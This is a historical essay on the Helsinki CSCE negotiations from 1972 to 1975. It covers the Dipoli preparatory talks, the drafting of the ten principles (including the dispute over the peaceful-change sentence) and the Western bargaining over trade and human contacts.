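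In January Kissinger gave Dobrynin a paper saying that the United States would support the June date and that governments need not finally agree the committees' terms of reference before the conference opened. The United States would not oppose an agenda item on a permanent organ, which Moscow wanted, and would try to limit the military measures to voluntary notice of manoeuvres and invitations to observers. Conceding on the terms of reference would have given away what the European Community's nine members were about to press for. But Sonnenfeldt said that Washington should co-operate with Moscow only so far as this did not set it against its allies, and the allies negotiated the terms anyway.

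In a September 1971 memorandum quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Sonnenfeldt complained to Kissinger that Brandt had "mortgaged his policies to Brezhnev" and would have to make concessions in stages. Fifteen months later Moscow was asking Washington for a concession too. Bahr and Kissinger had both traded attendance at the conference for something outside it, but Bonn went on to develop aims for the conference itself, while the White House left most of the agenda to others.

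### The preparatory talks at Dipoli

The preparatory talks nearly began without West Germany. The Finnish hosts planned to seat it under F, for Federal Republic, and East Germany under G, which would have made East Germany look like the representative of the whole nation. Hakkarainen observes that Bonn had nothing of its own to bargain with on so small a matter. It therefore won the backing of the Community and then of NATO, and on 21 November 1972, the day before the talks opened, it threatened to stay away. The threat worked because the allies lost nothing by supporting it, and the Finns reprinted the name cards overnight in French, which put both German states under A for Allemagne.

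Brian Fall, the deputy head of the British delegation, recalled in *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020), an account by the British Foreign Office's historians, that the Russians wanted the talks to last a week and a half and settle only the agenda, date and place. The talks lasted 199 days, and Western delegations refused to commit to a conference until they were sure it would discuss their subjects in detail. By Christmas the ambassadors had agreed on the rules for their own talks and, provisionally, on a conference in three stages. In January the Western governments submitted a draft agenda and draft instructions for each committee, which the Nine had prepared under French leadership.

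Delegations had brought proposals on subjects ranging from troop movements to book fairs. The ambassadors sorted these into baskets, then wrote terms of reference for each committee and sub-committee. Hakkarainen explains that they fought hard over these texts because the conference had to discuss everything in the Blue Book and could discuss nothing else. Any change also needed consensus, so a state that lost a phrase at Dipoli could not expect to get it back at Geneva.

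The verbs in the Blue Book of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe therefore mattered. The committee on trade "could discuss" most-favoured-nation treatment, meaning the lowest tariffs that a country grants to any partner. The security committee had to submit proposals on advance notice of large manoeuvres, but only to "study the question" of notice for other troop movements. The sub-committee on human contacts "shall prepare proposals to facilitate freer movement and contacts". Western governments had disagreed about that wording. NATO's formula was "freer movement", the Community preferred the milder "human contacts", and the Canadians objected that nobody won concessions from Moscow by softening a position unilaterally. The Blue Book uses "human contacts" as the heading and includes both ideas in the sentence below it.

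By accepting this text, Moscow conceded that governments could properly negotiate over human contacts. It also agreed that a committee must produce proposals on them, and it could no longer remove the subject from the agenda. But it had not promised to let anyone leave, and it could still block any wording at Geneva. The text also gave it some protection by referring to "mutually acceptable conditions" and requiring all proposals on contacts to respect the principles in Basket I, including non-intervention in internal affairs. The Polish government had seen the danger early, calling freer circulation of ideas a means of "ideological infiltration".

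The frontier principles also contained a concession. States were to apply them to one another "irrespective of their political, economic or social systems", so the principles covered relations between the Soviet Union and its allies. The American secretary of state, William Rogers, had set this as an aim in December, and the Canadians thought the wording contradicted the Brezhnev Doctrine.

Moscow received an opening date of 3 July 1973, a separate line for the inviolability of frontiers and a chance to propose a permanent organisation under the fourth agenda item. It was not promised the summit it hoped for, because the Blue Book left participants to decide during the conference when the third stage would be held and whether leaders or ministers would attend. Rogers had wanted to delay that decision until he could judge progress on Western aims. The West could no longer bargain over whether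 to attend the conference, but it could still refuse to end it with a summit.

British and American accounts differ on who achieved this. The British ambassador, Thomas Elliott, credited preparation in NATO and among the Nine, and observed that the Russians could count on only six of the thirty-four delegations. An American paper in the Ford Library puts the United States first among those who got Basket III onto the agenda. Rogers did ask the allies to insist on a separate item, which supports the paper's claim. But only weeks later Kissinger was offering Dobrynin a looser arrangement, so the British account seems more accurate on the terms of reference.

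### Conditions, agenda and committees

Western governments had good reason to settle Berlin before the conference, because the opening itself would treat East Germany as an equal, whatever the delegates later wrote. When attendance alone gives the other side something it wants, the time for a government to ask for something in return is before it attends. Such conditions can also bring concrete results in exchange for small concessions. By June 1972 the West had a Berlin agreement in force and had given little more than its willingness to talk.

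Bonn's experience shows how such a condition goes wrong. A government cannot say what would satisfy it, its allies start to ask how long they must wait, and the other side quotes an earlier promise back at it. Exit visas and newspapers would have made poor entry conditions because Moscow would have had to give way on them before seeing any text on frontiers, and would probably have refused or made a token concession. During the talks, it could weigh them against a draft text. If such demands are left for the talks, however, the other side may get its part first and lose interest in the rest, which is why the Western delegations at Dipoli held back the opening date.

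The breadth of the agenda raised a similar difficulty. In 1969 the Polish foreign minister, Stefan Jędrychowski, feared that Moscow, in its hurry, would settle for a short agenda of non-use of force and economic co-operation, and that Poland would lose the recognition of its frontier. A short agenda is quicker to negotiate and gives outsiders fewer chances to raise their own demands. The Turkish government warned that a conference where anyone could raise any topic would do more harm than good. Malta nearly proved this at Dipoli, where it held up the consensus by demanding that Arab states take part after the delegations had agreed on all the major points.

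An agenda limited to the subjects Moscow wanted to discuss would have given the European Community governments no reason to attend. The delegates agreed on a wide agenda but left out troop numbers, which Washington, Paris and Moscow all wanted excluded. An agenda should cover enough that every main party would lose something by walking out, but leave out matters that none of them came to discuss and that would keep stopping the talks.

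Separate committees gave each subject its own experts and meetings, and made it obvious when one of them had produced nothing. A single committee could have traded a clause on frontiers directly for a clause on visas, but it would have had to take the subjects in order and might never have reached the last ones. Running separate committees took many people and a lot of time. By Hakkarainen's count, the second stage had twenty-one working bodies, more than four hundred delegates and 2,341 official meetings.

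With the work divided among committees, if one finished early, its sponsors could have proposed adopting its text while the others carried on. The Blue Book prevented this by requiring the conference to adopt all its final documents at the close of the third stage, though it left open whether there would be one document or several.

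## Writing the ten principles

At Dipoli the ambassadors had settled the list of ten principles and their order, but not what the signatories would promise under each heading. A sub-committee in Geneva began that work in the autumn of 1973, and France tabled the first Western draft on 19 October. In the finished *Final Act* the signatories make these promises to one another:

| Principle | What each signatory undertakes |
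| --- | --- |
| I. Sovereign equality | To respect the others' legal equality, political systems, laws, and choice of alliance or neutrality |
| II. Refraining from the threat or use of force | Not to threaten or use force, even in reprisal |
| III. Inviolability of frontiers | Not to assault any frontier in Europe or seek to seize another signatory's territory |
| IV. Territorial integrity of states | Not to occupy or acquire another's territory by force, and not to recognise such gains as legal |
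| V. Peaceful settlement of disputes | To use negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means of its own choice |
| VI. Non-intervention in internal affairs | Not to intervene in matters within another's domestic jurisdiction |
| VII. Respect for human rights | To respect human rights and fundamental freedoms, including freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief |
| VIII. Self-determination of peoples | To respect every people's right to determine its own political status |
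| IX. Co-operation among states | To develop co-operation, especially in the fields that the conference covered |
| X. Good faith | To fulfil its obligations under international law, and to implement the Final Act |

Moscow cared most about frontiers and non-intervention. The European Community's nine members wanted principles on human rights and self-determination, and Hakkarainen counts getting a separate principle for each among their main successes in Basket I. Switzerland wanted recognition of its neutrality, which it got in Principle I, and Turkey wanted to avoid wording that would limit its options in Cyprus.

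### Frontiers, intervention and rights

In Principle III the signatories "regard as inviolable all one another's frontiers", and those of every other European state. They will "therefore" refrain "now and in the future from assaulting these frontiers". The "therefore" ties inviolability to a ban on assault. They also renounce any demand for the "seizure and usurpation" of territory. They do not call any frontier final or lawfully drawn, and a government can still argue for moving a frontier by consent.

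Principle VI begins with a broad promise to refrain from any intervention, "direct or indirect, individual or collective", in another state's domestic affairs. The signatories accordingly promise not to intervene with armed force, use military, political or economic coercion to gain advantages, or help terrorists and others trying to overthrow a government by violence. A Western ambassador who complains about a refused exit visa is doing none of these things, but a Soviet official could cite the broad opening promise to call the complaint indirect intervention.

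The principle also applies "regardless of their mutual relations", so it covers allies. This was useful to Romania, which wanted language on sovereignty and non-intervention partly as protection against Moscow. The Canadians had noticed at Dipoli that the principles contradicted the Brezhnev Doctrine, and Hamilton, in his paper for Kandiah and Staerck, concludes that the finished Decalogue implicitly rejected it. The wording rules out an invasion like that of Czechoslovakia in 1968, but the Soviet leaders never had to admit that they had abandoned the doctrine.

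Principle VII, on human rights, is the longest of the ten. In it the signatories called respect for human rights "an essential factor" for peace and friendly relations between states, which contradicted Gromyko's view that a citizen's visit to a sick relative had nothing to do with war and peace. They also confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". Most of the principles cover states' obligations to one another, but in this one governments acknowledged that their own citizens could make claims on them.

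Under Principle VIII, peoples "always have the right" to determine their internal and external political status, "when and as they wish". The word "always" was valuable to West Germany because it meant that the German people still had this right after two German states were founded in 1949. The principle also gave some protection to governments that feared secession, because the signatories were to apply it in conformity with the rules of international law on territorial integrity.

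### Where to put nineteen words on frontiers

The longest fight over the Decalogue was about one sentence in Principle I, which begins "They consider that their frontiers can be changed" and then gives the conditions for changing them. The West German government saw the 1970 treaties with Moscow and Warsaw as a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement that left the final settlement open. When it signed the Moscow treaty, it also sent the Soviet government a letter stating its aim of a peaceful Europe in which the German nation would regain its unity. A declaration by 35 states that repeated the promise about frontiers but left out the aim in the letter would have weakened Bonn's position. Guido Brunner, who led the West German delegation at Dipoli, feared a "renegotiation of the Moscow Treaty".

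Hakkarainen shows how Bonn used different arguments to win over different allies. It told the United States, Britain and France that anything resembling a peace treaty would damage their own rights in Germany as occupying powers. It told the other Community members that a future European Union might also change or abolish frontiers. These arguments persuaded Western governments to include the possibility of peaceful change in the French draft, under the principle of the inviolability of frontiers. By March 1974 a draft of that principle had a bracketed sentence on peaceful change.

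On 5 April the sub-committee agreed the text on inviolability and moved the sentence on peaceful change to a separate sheet, to be placed later in "one of the principles". The Soviet Union had for the first time accepted an explicit reference to peaceful change, but separating the sentence made its wording dangerous for Bonn. It allowed frontier changes "only in accordance with international law", by peaceful means and by agreement. In its original place, the sentence would have qualified the promise not to assault frontiers, but on its own it could make legality an extra condition. Even if two states peacefully agreed to merge, Moscow could object that the inviolability of frontiers was part of international law and took precedence.

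Hamilton's account in Kandiah and Staerck puts more of the blame on Bonn. In the British view, the West Germans suddenly stopped insisting in March that the two provisions belonged together. The British opposed this mainly for tactical reasons, because they thought peaceful change was "the one real bargaining counter which the West possessed". The Soviet delegation won its point and went on resisting in the other baskets. Hakkarainen, by contrast, emphasises that Bonn's allies left it isolated in the sub-committee. The two accounts are compatible if the West German delegation gave way on separating the provisions before it realised how much the placing mattered. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, who became foreign minister in May 1974, also thought the delegation had conceded too much too easily.

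Genscher was born in Halle, in what had become East Germany, and took up the issue himself. In June he told the American, British and French foreign ministers that no West German government could sign a text that did not deal clearly with peaceful change. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, replied that reopening an agreed text was a serious matter and that nobody had supported Bonn's reservation in Geneva. But he took the problem to Moscow. Gromyko again refused to put the sentence under inviolability and offered to put it under sovereign equality instead. Kissinger told him this would require new wording and wrote out a version, which the American delegation registered in Geneva on 26 July. The negotiators then argued about where to put the words "in accordance with international law".

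| Date | Proposed by | Conditions for changing frontiers | Difficulty for Bonn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 April 1974 | Sub-committee | "only in accordance with international law through peaceful means and by agreement" | Legality becomes an extra condition |
| 26 July 1974 | United States | "through peaceful means and by agreement", with international law at the head of the sentence | None |
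| 26 September 1974 | Gromyko, who disowned it in October | "in accordance with international law, only through peaceful means and by agreement" | The word "only" |
| 21 January 1975 | United States | "through peaceful means and by agreement", with international law before "that their frontiers" | Acceptable, but Washington sent it without consulting Bonn first |
| 17 February 1975 | Gromyko | "in accordance with international law, by peaceful means and by agreement" | No comma before "in accordance" |
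| 17 March 1975 | United States, after Bonn's correction | The February wording with that comma | None |

West German lawyers held that the earlier the reference to international law came, the better for Bonn. With a comma on either side, the reference is an aside in which the states merely note that a peaceful and agreed change is lawful. Without the first comma, it looks like one of three tests that a change must pass. The comma was described in an internal West German paper of 21 February 1975 as "an indispensable goal". Kissinger considered such details "totally ridiculous", but he was willing to take the criticism from Moscow so that Bonn could avoid it.

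The Soviet side also tried to divide its opponents. Gromyko told Kissinger that the West Germans were calling the text an American draft, which made Washington look like the only obstacle. Several contradictory Soviet versions were soon circulating. Bonn responded by making sure that the Nine supported each new formula and by insisting that the West refuse a second reading of the principles until the question was settled. The refusal mattered because the text on inviolability, which the Soviet Union valued most, would remain provisional until the delegates had gone through the whole declaration again.

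When the Americans and the Russians agreed on the final wording at the beginning of March, Italian diplomats complained that nobody had consulted them. According to Bürgisser and Zala, the diplomats thought the formula was the same as the Soviet one and left the West with nothing to bargain with. Their complaint about consultation was fair, because the future of European union concerned Italy as much as West Germany. But they judged the wording too harshly, because Gromyko had given up "only", which the Americans regarded as a major concession, and had then accepted the comma.

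Moscow kept the sentence on changing frontiers out of the principle on their inviolability, which is therefore written as an unqualified promise. The sentence appears instead in Principle I, between a clause on foreign relations and one on alliances. Whether the sentence limits the promise depends on how the principles relate to one another.

### Laws and regulations

The Soviet delegation also fought over Basket III, and the outcome changed the wording of the ten principles. At Dipoli it had demanded that all measures on human contacts and information be subject to a reference to non-interference, but it dropped this demand on 17 May 1973. In Geneva it made a stronger one, asking for a preamble that would make all of Basket III conditional on sovereignty, non-interference and each country's own legislation. Brezhnev repeated this demand in a letter to Brandt in January 1974 and added national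 customs to the list.

Such a preamble would have made most of Basket III ineffective. A West German diplomat, Götz von Groll, complained that the left hand was destroying what the right hand had just achieved. Suppose a government promises to look favourably on applications to join a relative abroad, but its own regulations forbid most citizens to leave. If the regulations take precedence, officials can refuse their applications without breaking the promise. The government can also change its regulations whenever it likes, so it alone decides what it owes.

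By June 1974 the Swiss government believed the negotiations were "undoubtedly in crisis". The Finns proposed a compromise that Washington and Moscow had privately agreed, but it did not satisfy the Nine. Even Western ministers were willing to give some ground, and in July Genscher and Kissinger agreed that the preamble to Basket III could mention respect for "laws and regulations", provided that it contained no further political, economic or cultural restrictions.

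At the end of the month the neutral and non-aligned states, a group that included Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, presented what they called a package deal. As Bürgisser and Zala describe it, states would carry out Basket III with respect for sovereignty and non-interference, as Moscow wished, but also in line with human rights and international obligations, as the West demanded. The solution appears in three places in the *Final Act*:

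- In Principle I, the signatories respect each other's "right to determine its laws and regulations".
- In Principle X, they undertake to conform with their legal obligations when they exercise that right, and to "pay due regard to and implement" the Final Act.
- In the preamble to Basket III, they refer to respect for the principles of the Decalogue as a whole and do not mention national laws.

Moscow got its phrase about national law, but in Principle I instead of at the head of Basket III, where it would have made the basket apply only as far as national law allowed. Principle I treats making laws as one of the ordinary rights of a state, alongside choosing a political system, and nobody in the West disputed that states make their own laws. Principle X then limits how they use this right. A state that relies on its passport regulations must explain how they are compatible with the promises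 it made at Helsinki.

The explanation could be thin, because "paying due regard" to a text is a weak duty. A government could claim to have considered a promise carefully before deciding against it. Legal obligations were stricter. The Soviet Union had ratified the two United Nations covenants on human rights in 1973, and they came into force in 1976. The covenant on civil and political rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, though it permits restrictions for reasons such as national security and public order. Soviet lawyers could use those exceptions, but they would then be arguing about the limits of an international duty.

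The Soviet leaders overestimated how much they had gained from the package deal. In August 1974 they told the Austrians that most of the disputed points were settled and that the conference could finish "within a few months". It took almost another year, because the negotiators had agreed on the general conditions for Basket III but still had to write most of its text.

### One rule for reading all ten

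The delegations still had to decide whether some principles would rank above others. The Soviet Union wanted the inviolability of frontiers to stand alone as the most prominent result of the conference. Helmut Schmidt, who succeeded Brandt in May 1974, told Brezhnev that October that the formula on peaceful change needed the same status as the other principles. The Italian delegation similarly insisted throughout the conference that decisions in Basket III had the same value as those in Basket I.

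A paragraph after Principle X of the Decalogue sets out how the ten principles relate to one another. The signatories declare that all the principles are of "primary significance" and promise to apply them "equally and unreservedly", interpreting each in the light of the other nine. Governments therefore may not rank the principles or read one in isolation.

This repairs much of what Bonn lost when the sentence on peaceful change moved to Principle I. Principle III, on frontiers, has to be read with Principle I, so a change by agreement cannot violate a frontier. It also has to be read with Principle VIII, on self-determination. West Germany could therefore present reunification as something the Decalogue permitted, even though Principle III contained no exception for it. Reunification would still need the consent of East Germany and, in practice, of the Soviet Union.

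The paragraph has a similar effect on human rights. Suppose a Soviet official refuses to discuss a family's exit visas because they are an internal matter under Principle VI. A Western diplomat can reply that Principle VI must be read together with Principle VII, in which the Soviet Union called human rights an essential factor in friendly relations, and that Principle X requires it to implement the rest of the Final Act, including Basket III. The official can still argue about the particular family, but he cannot consistently refuse to discuss the subject on grounds of non-intervention, because he would be invoking one principle while denying the equal standing of another. If he answers that the Decalogue is only a declaration, then its commitments on frontiers are only declarations too.

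But the paragraph also means that human rights have to take account of non-intervention. The official could reply that the Soviet Union, as a sovereign state, chooses how it respects human rights, and that public complaints from abroad go too far. Because the principles are equal, both sides have to consider each of them, but they have no way to decide which should yield.

No outside body could settle disputes for the signatories. Switzerland had proposed a European system for doing so, but they agreed only to send the draft to a meeting of experts after the first follow-up meeting in 1977. The Act has no rule allowing a state to suspend one principle because another state has broken a different one, and its statement that the principles apply "unreservedly" suggests that states may not do so. Western governments would in any case have been unlikely to threaten Poland's frontier over a refused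 visa. But they could point out that a government that treats one principle as meaningless weakens the others, including the one it had wanted most.

France worried that a set of general principles might dilute the rights of the four powers in Berlin and Germany, so it proposed a paragraph safeguarding existing treaties. Italian diplomats objected that reaffirming all treaties could indirectly legitimise the Brezhnev Doctrine, presumably because the Soviet Union had treaties with its own allies. As a compromise, the signatories of the Final Act note that the declaration "does not affect their rights and obligations", while paying due regard to the principles, particularly the duty to fulfil international obligations in good faith. This protected the occupying powers and made it harder to use an alliance treaty as an excuse for ignoring the ten principles.

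The publisher's description of Bürgisser and Zala calls the Final Act "deliberately ambiguous", which fits the Decalogue. Some of the people who wrote it doubted that it meant much. In July 1975 Roy Reeve, a young British diplomat in Geneva, circulated a parody called the "Ultimate Act", in which the participating states made clear that "they are not committed to anything". Thomas Delworth, the head of the Canadian delegation, took the text more seriously. He thought that as a whole it was "tilted in our direction", and that the Soviet Union had invested too much in it to pretend later that it had never happened. So he wanted Canada to publicise how far Moscow had fallen short of its aims, before Soviet propaganda could shape the discussion.

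### What recognition was worth

Many Western commentators believed that Moscow had won. Three days before the summit opened, the *New York Times* columnist William Safire called it a "Super Yalta" that would put Washington's "seal of approval" on Russian domination of Eastern Europe. Brown and Romano (2015) argue in *Forty years later, the signing of the Helsinki Final Act...* that the West had given away very little, because legally binding treaties had recognised all the borders by December 1972. The Final Act declared frontiers inviolable but not immutable, and included a Western-designed clause on changing them peacefully.

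The argument about wording is sound, but the claim about earlier recognition is a little too strong. West Germany signed its treaty with Czechoslovakia only in December 1973. The United States had never recognised the 1940 Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and did not do so at Helsinki. Still, the main disputed frontiers, between the two German states and between Germany and Poland, were already settled in practice. The treaties also had more legal force than the Helsinki declaration, which was only politically binding.

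Even so, these treaties were mostly agreements between West Germany and its neighbours, and Bonn maintained that they settled nothing permanently. Helsinki offered Moscow more, because the American president and the leaders of nearly every European country would accept the same principle together, in public. Bonn's behaviour is good evidence that this could matter, because it would not have fought for eleven months over one sentence if it had thought that a declaration by 35 states could add nothing to the treaties it had already ratified.

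In his report from Moscow, Sir Terence Garvey did not expect the Act's lack of legal force or the sentence on peaceful change to spoil this political gain for the Russians. They could use it in propaganda at home, and they wanted people in Eastern Europe who had hoped for change to take note. The endorsement harmed those people in a way that a comparison of treaty texts does not show. Western governments gave up little of their own, which is partly why they were able to make the concession. But people in Eastern Europe could now cite the principles on non-intervention, self-determination and human rights, which the treaties on frontiers had not given them.

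Brown and Romano argue mostly that the West gave up little, while Garvey argues that Moscow believed it had received a lot. Both can be right, and a package depends on the two sides valuing the same terms differently. Kissinger had told President Ford in August 1974 that the document was "meaningless", yet Brezhnev pressed one Western leader after another to finish it at a summit. He wanted the prestige of the ceremony, which no draft agreed in Geneva could provide. In the spring of 1975 he still needed Western leaders to travel to Helsinki, and they had not yet agreed to a date.

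## Bargaining over trade and human contacts, 1973 to 1975

While one sub-committee in Geneva argued over frontiers, others were drafting Basket II of the Final Act, on trade, and Basket III, which covered families, newspapers and travel. Eastern governments made most of the requests in Basket II, and Western governments made most of them in Basket III. The obvious bargain was to exchange Western credits and machinery for Soviet exit visas, but the negotiators hardly attempted it, mostly because of how trade between the blocs worked.

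### Trade, credits and technology

Eastern planners wanted easier access to Western markets, loans, and technology that their own industries could not supply. They asked for an end to quotas and for most-favoured-nation tariffs, the lowest that a country charges anyone. They needed loans because they sold too little in the West to pay for what they wanted to buy there. Technology was the most sensitive request. Most NATO members and Japan agreed, through a committee known as CoCom, on lists of strategic goods that they would not sell to communist countries.

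Western governments doubted that the Soviet Union could match a tariff cut with one of equal value. When a market economy cuts a tariff, foreign goods become cheaper and private firms buy more of them. In the Soviet Union, state trading organisations decided what to import, so a lower tariff might not increase imports. Western negotiators therefore asked for reciprocity in forms that a planned economy could provide, namely direct contact between sellers and users, offices and telephones for foreign firms, and regular economic statistics. A West German maker of machine tools, for example, normally dealt with a trade organisation in Moscow and might never meet the engineers who would use his machines. He also had few published figures to help him guess what the next five-year plan would require.

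Neither side got much. In the Final Act the signatories "recognize the beneficial effects which can result" from most-favoured-nation treatment, but they do not promise to grant it. They "note the importance of monetary and financial questions" but do not commit anyone to lend. They "express their intention to remove obstacles" to scientific and technological co-operation without mentioning export controls, and the CoCom lists stayed in force. Western governments obtained a clause against trade that causes "serious injury" to domestic producers, which they could cite against cheap Eastern goods.

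The provisions that the West wanted are slightly more specific. Governments "will promote the publication" of statistics on production, national income, budgets, consumption and productivity, and will examine requests to open business offices "as favourably as possible". A Soviet ministry could publish late and selective figures and refuse requests for offices without clearly breaking these commitments. The preamble to the basket mentions reciprocity and "advantages and obligations of comparable scale", but no government had to say how it would measure that scale.

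The main Western governments had their own reasons to keep Basket II vague. The United States preferred to negotiate on trade elsewhere, and its delegation took care that nothing in the text conflicted with the American Trade Act of 1974. The Nine had transferred much of their trade policy to the European Community, which Moscow still ignored. According to Bürgisser and Zala, the European Commission wanted the conference to bring normal relations with Eastern Europe, but did not want member states to make political or economic sacrifices for them.

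Withholding trade was also a weak threat, partly because Western governments expected to gain from selling. Western firms wanted the orders, and the Soviet Union could get loans and factories through separate agreements with Western European governments and banks, whatever the committee in Geneva decided. Some officials also saw a political advantage in selling. In November 1975 Tom McNally, adviser to the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, wrote that growing Soviet dependence on Western technology was "a kind of Finlandisation in reverse", using the Western shorthand for a small country's deference to Moscow. Hamilton quotes the remark in his paper for Kandiah and Staerck.

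### Families, newspapers and broadcasts

Jörg Kastl, a senior NATO official, said that Moscow had at first imagined little more for Basket III than extra exchanges between La Scala and the Bolshoi. After the first months in Geneva, the Canadian delegation reported that the Warsaw Pact would accept only a statement of good intent on human contacts, surrounded by restrictions. In October 1973 the French told the sub-committee on information that two conceptions of information were clashing there, and that its task was to negotiate practical improvements. Western delegations did not try to settle the argument of principle, and the finished texts consist mostly of practical improvements.

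| Subject | Operative words in the Final Act | What a government undertook | What it could still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family visits | "will favourably consider" applications | To decide within a reasonable time, whichever country the relatives lived in, and to give priority to serious illness or death | Refuse the visit |
| Family reunification | "will deal in a positive and humanitarian spirit with" applications | To keep fees moderate and reconsider refusals at reasonably short intervals | Refuse again |
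| Marriages between citizens of different states | "will examine favourably" requests for exit or entry permits | To process the papers as it would for family reunification | Refuse the permit |
| Other travel | "intend to facilitate wider travel" | To simplify exit and entry procedures "gradually" | Set its own pace |
| Newspapers and books | "will encourage" firms to import more | To support contracts for more copies and titles | Choose the titles through a state importer |
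| Broadcasting | "express the hope" that the spread of radio information will continue | Nothing definite | Jam a station |
| Journalists | "intend" to examine visa requests "in a favourable spirit" | To grant accredited journalists multiple-entry visas by arrangement, and tell an expelled journalist the reasons | Expel a journalist, or close areas for security |

"Will" is stronger than "intend", and "intend" is stronger than "hope", but even the "will" clauses do not give a citizen the right to leave. A promise to consider an application favourably commits a government only to an attitude, and outsiders can seldom prove that an official lacked it. The firmer promises are about procedure. A family whose application to reunite is refused can apply again, and pays a fee only if the new application succeeds. Applying must not change the rights and obligations of the applicant or the applicant's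 relatives. A Western diplomat could ask what an application cost, or when the authorities had last considered it, without having to judge an official's attitude.

The broadcasting clause is the weakest. Swiss diplomats had proposed that governments should "guarantee unhindered reception" of one another's programmes. In September 1973, as the Geneva talks opened, the Soviet Union stopped jamming broadcasts in its citizens' languages by the Voice of America, the BBC and Deutsche Welle. It continued to jam Radio Liberty and Radio Free Europe, which the United States funded. Hamilton overstates the result in writing that the Final Act included arrangements to end jamming. The signatories only note that radio information has been spreading and hope that this will continue. Moscow's decision to stop jamming some stations helped listeners more than the clause did, but Moscow could reverse it at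 any time.

Basket III also had long texts on culture and education, which caused less trouble. Badalassi and Snyder's *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War* mentions cinemas, reading rooms and obstacles to the movement of artists and works of art among the subjects.

### The American list and the Nine's threat to adjourn

British diplomats had a plan for the Geneva stage (Stage II) before it began. In July 1973 Ambassador Elliott wrote from Helsinki that the West could use Moscow's wish for a summit to end Stage II on terms favourable to the West. Sir John Killick, the ambassador in Moscow, expected the West to play it "as long and hard in the Commissions as necessary". Hamilton calls the method that emerged "competing procrastination", since the Soviet delegation stalled on Basket III while Western delegations held back the principles in Basket I. American officials also expected the volume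 of texts on culture and education to slow the drafting and frustrate Moscow without anyone planning it.

Delay did Western governments little political harm at home. According to Hakkarainen, public interest in the conference was never high and soon faded, and the specialists in Geneva often wrote their own instructions. He also notes that Britain, France, West Germany and the United States all changed leaders in 1974. Gromyko hoped to benefit from these changes, and at the end of May he told Kissinger that he could not see how Helmut Schmidt and the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, could be more negative than their predecessors.

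Earlier that month Kissinger had agreed to give Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, some "top of our head" ideas about what would satisfy the West. Sonnenfeldt and Hartman (1974), in *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Kissinger*, drew up the list for him on 18 May. They regarded two items as indispensable: texts promising to facilitate family reunification and visits, and texts promising better access to foreign books and publications. They wanted three or four more from a list of six:

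- better working conditions for journalists
- acceptance in principle of freer religious contacts
- some willingness to let other governments open libraries and reading rooms
- general language on freer travel
- fewer restrictions on travel inside a country
- language against radio jamming.

Kissinger's advisers wanted the texts "generally worded", so that governments would take on a political and moral obligation without committing to detailed courses of action. They also advised him to warn Dobrynin that Washington could not "deliver" its allies. The State Department's editors found no record that Kissinger gave Dobrynin the list.

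The list is still a useful measure because it records what American officials would have accepted fourteen months before the end. The Final Act contains both indispensable items. It also has provisions on journalists, religious contacts and freer travel, and a promise to ease rules on the movement of foreign visitors, "with due regard to security requirements". Instead of allowing foreign-run reading rooms, the signatories declared an intention to make imported publications easier to read and borrow in their own libraries. On jamming they expressed only a hope. The West therefore got four of the six optional items, just above the American minimum. It gained more in the detail, because the provisions on fees, repeated applications and the applicant's rights are more specific than anything on the list, and the Nine and the neutrals had kept asking for such provisions after Washington would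 have settled.

Patience explains only part of this. By the time Sonnenfeldt and Hartman wrote, the Soviet delegation had let the sub-committee provisionally register a text on family visits. Family reunification was harder, and the two men reported that the delegations had not yet seriously discussed it.

On 22 May 1974 the American mission in Geneva reported that the heads of the Nine's delegations were deeply pessimistic. They were thinking of telling Moscow that they would adjourn the talks, perhaps in July and perhaps without a date for resuming, unless there was progress on Basket III and the military measures. Brezhnev heard some version of this threat. In a letter that the Soviet embassy delivered on 8 June, he complained to Nixon that the conference was "unjustifiedly delayed" and that some people were talking of suspending it for the summer or longer. He asked for a quick finish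 and a signing by the "supreme leaders", and suggested that governments could expand the results later, as détente advanced. That would have given Moscow its frontier principles at once and postponed the provisions on human contacts.

The Nine's foreign ministers replied publicly on 10 June that they expected Geneva to produce "the material results that alone will set the stage for the final phase". The next day Genscher's political director, Günther van Well, told Kissinger that the Nine agreed with West Germany's four conditions for a summit. Three covered the wording and placement of the sentence on changing frontiers, the equal standing of the principles, and military measures that applied to all participants. The fourth, the only one from Basket III, was concrete results on family reunions, family contacts and marriages. Kissinger asked whether the allies wanted "to sell a summit in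 return for Soviet concessions" or did not want one at all. Van Well confirmed that they would go to a summit if Moscow met the four conditions.

Kissinger wanted to offer the same ceremony as the Nine, but in return for progress in the troop talks (MBFR). On 31 May he told Nixon, who was about to visit Brezhnev, that Washington was holding up the conference until Nixon got to Moscow, and that he might "get something in MBFR for CSCE".

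### The date of the summit

The Soviet position eased in the autumn of 1974. Italian diplomats thought they were the first to notice, at an informal meeting in early October. By December the delegates had a text on family reunification, which Delworth, the Canadian delegate, called the greatest single achievement so far. He credited months of Western persistence and a series of Soviet concessions around the time Brezhnev met President Ford at Vladivostok in November and Giscard in December. Brezhnev wanted both leaders to attend the closing summit.

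Western governments then lost some of this advantage when they began to treat the summit as settled. The Nine had adopted June or July 1975 as a target for the final stage. In a conversation of 30 January 1975, printed in *Concluding CSCE, January 1975–July 1975*, Callaghan told Kissinger that the British accepted the idea of a summit but did not want to give it away yet. Kissinger answered, "We have given it all away already." He advised agreeing to the summit "98 percent", keeping an escape route, and tying the date to progress in Geneva. He thought a long negotiation would not improve the texts, and that the prospect of a summit was useful mainly because it would keep Moscow's behavior moderate until then.

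On 10 February a briefing item for Ford reported that the conference had registered no new text for the first time in many months. The Soviet delegation assumed that the West had accepted a summit in June or July, and seemed confident that this would force the Western and neutral delegations to drop their more ambitious proposals. A deadline puts pressure on whichever side would be more embarrassed to miss it, and once Western leaders had let people expect a summer summit, they too would have had to explain a failure.

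The stalemate in Basket III lasted into the spring. According to Hansard (1975), Roy Hattersley, a British minister, admitted to the Commons on 30 April that progress there had been "rather slow". His Conservative questioner, Iain Sproat, asked him to confirm that Moscow had made no concessions for three weeks. In January, British officials had listed the main issues as journalists' working conditions, jamming and a short preamble.

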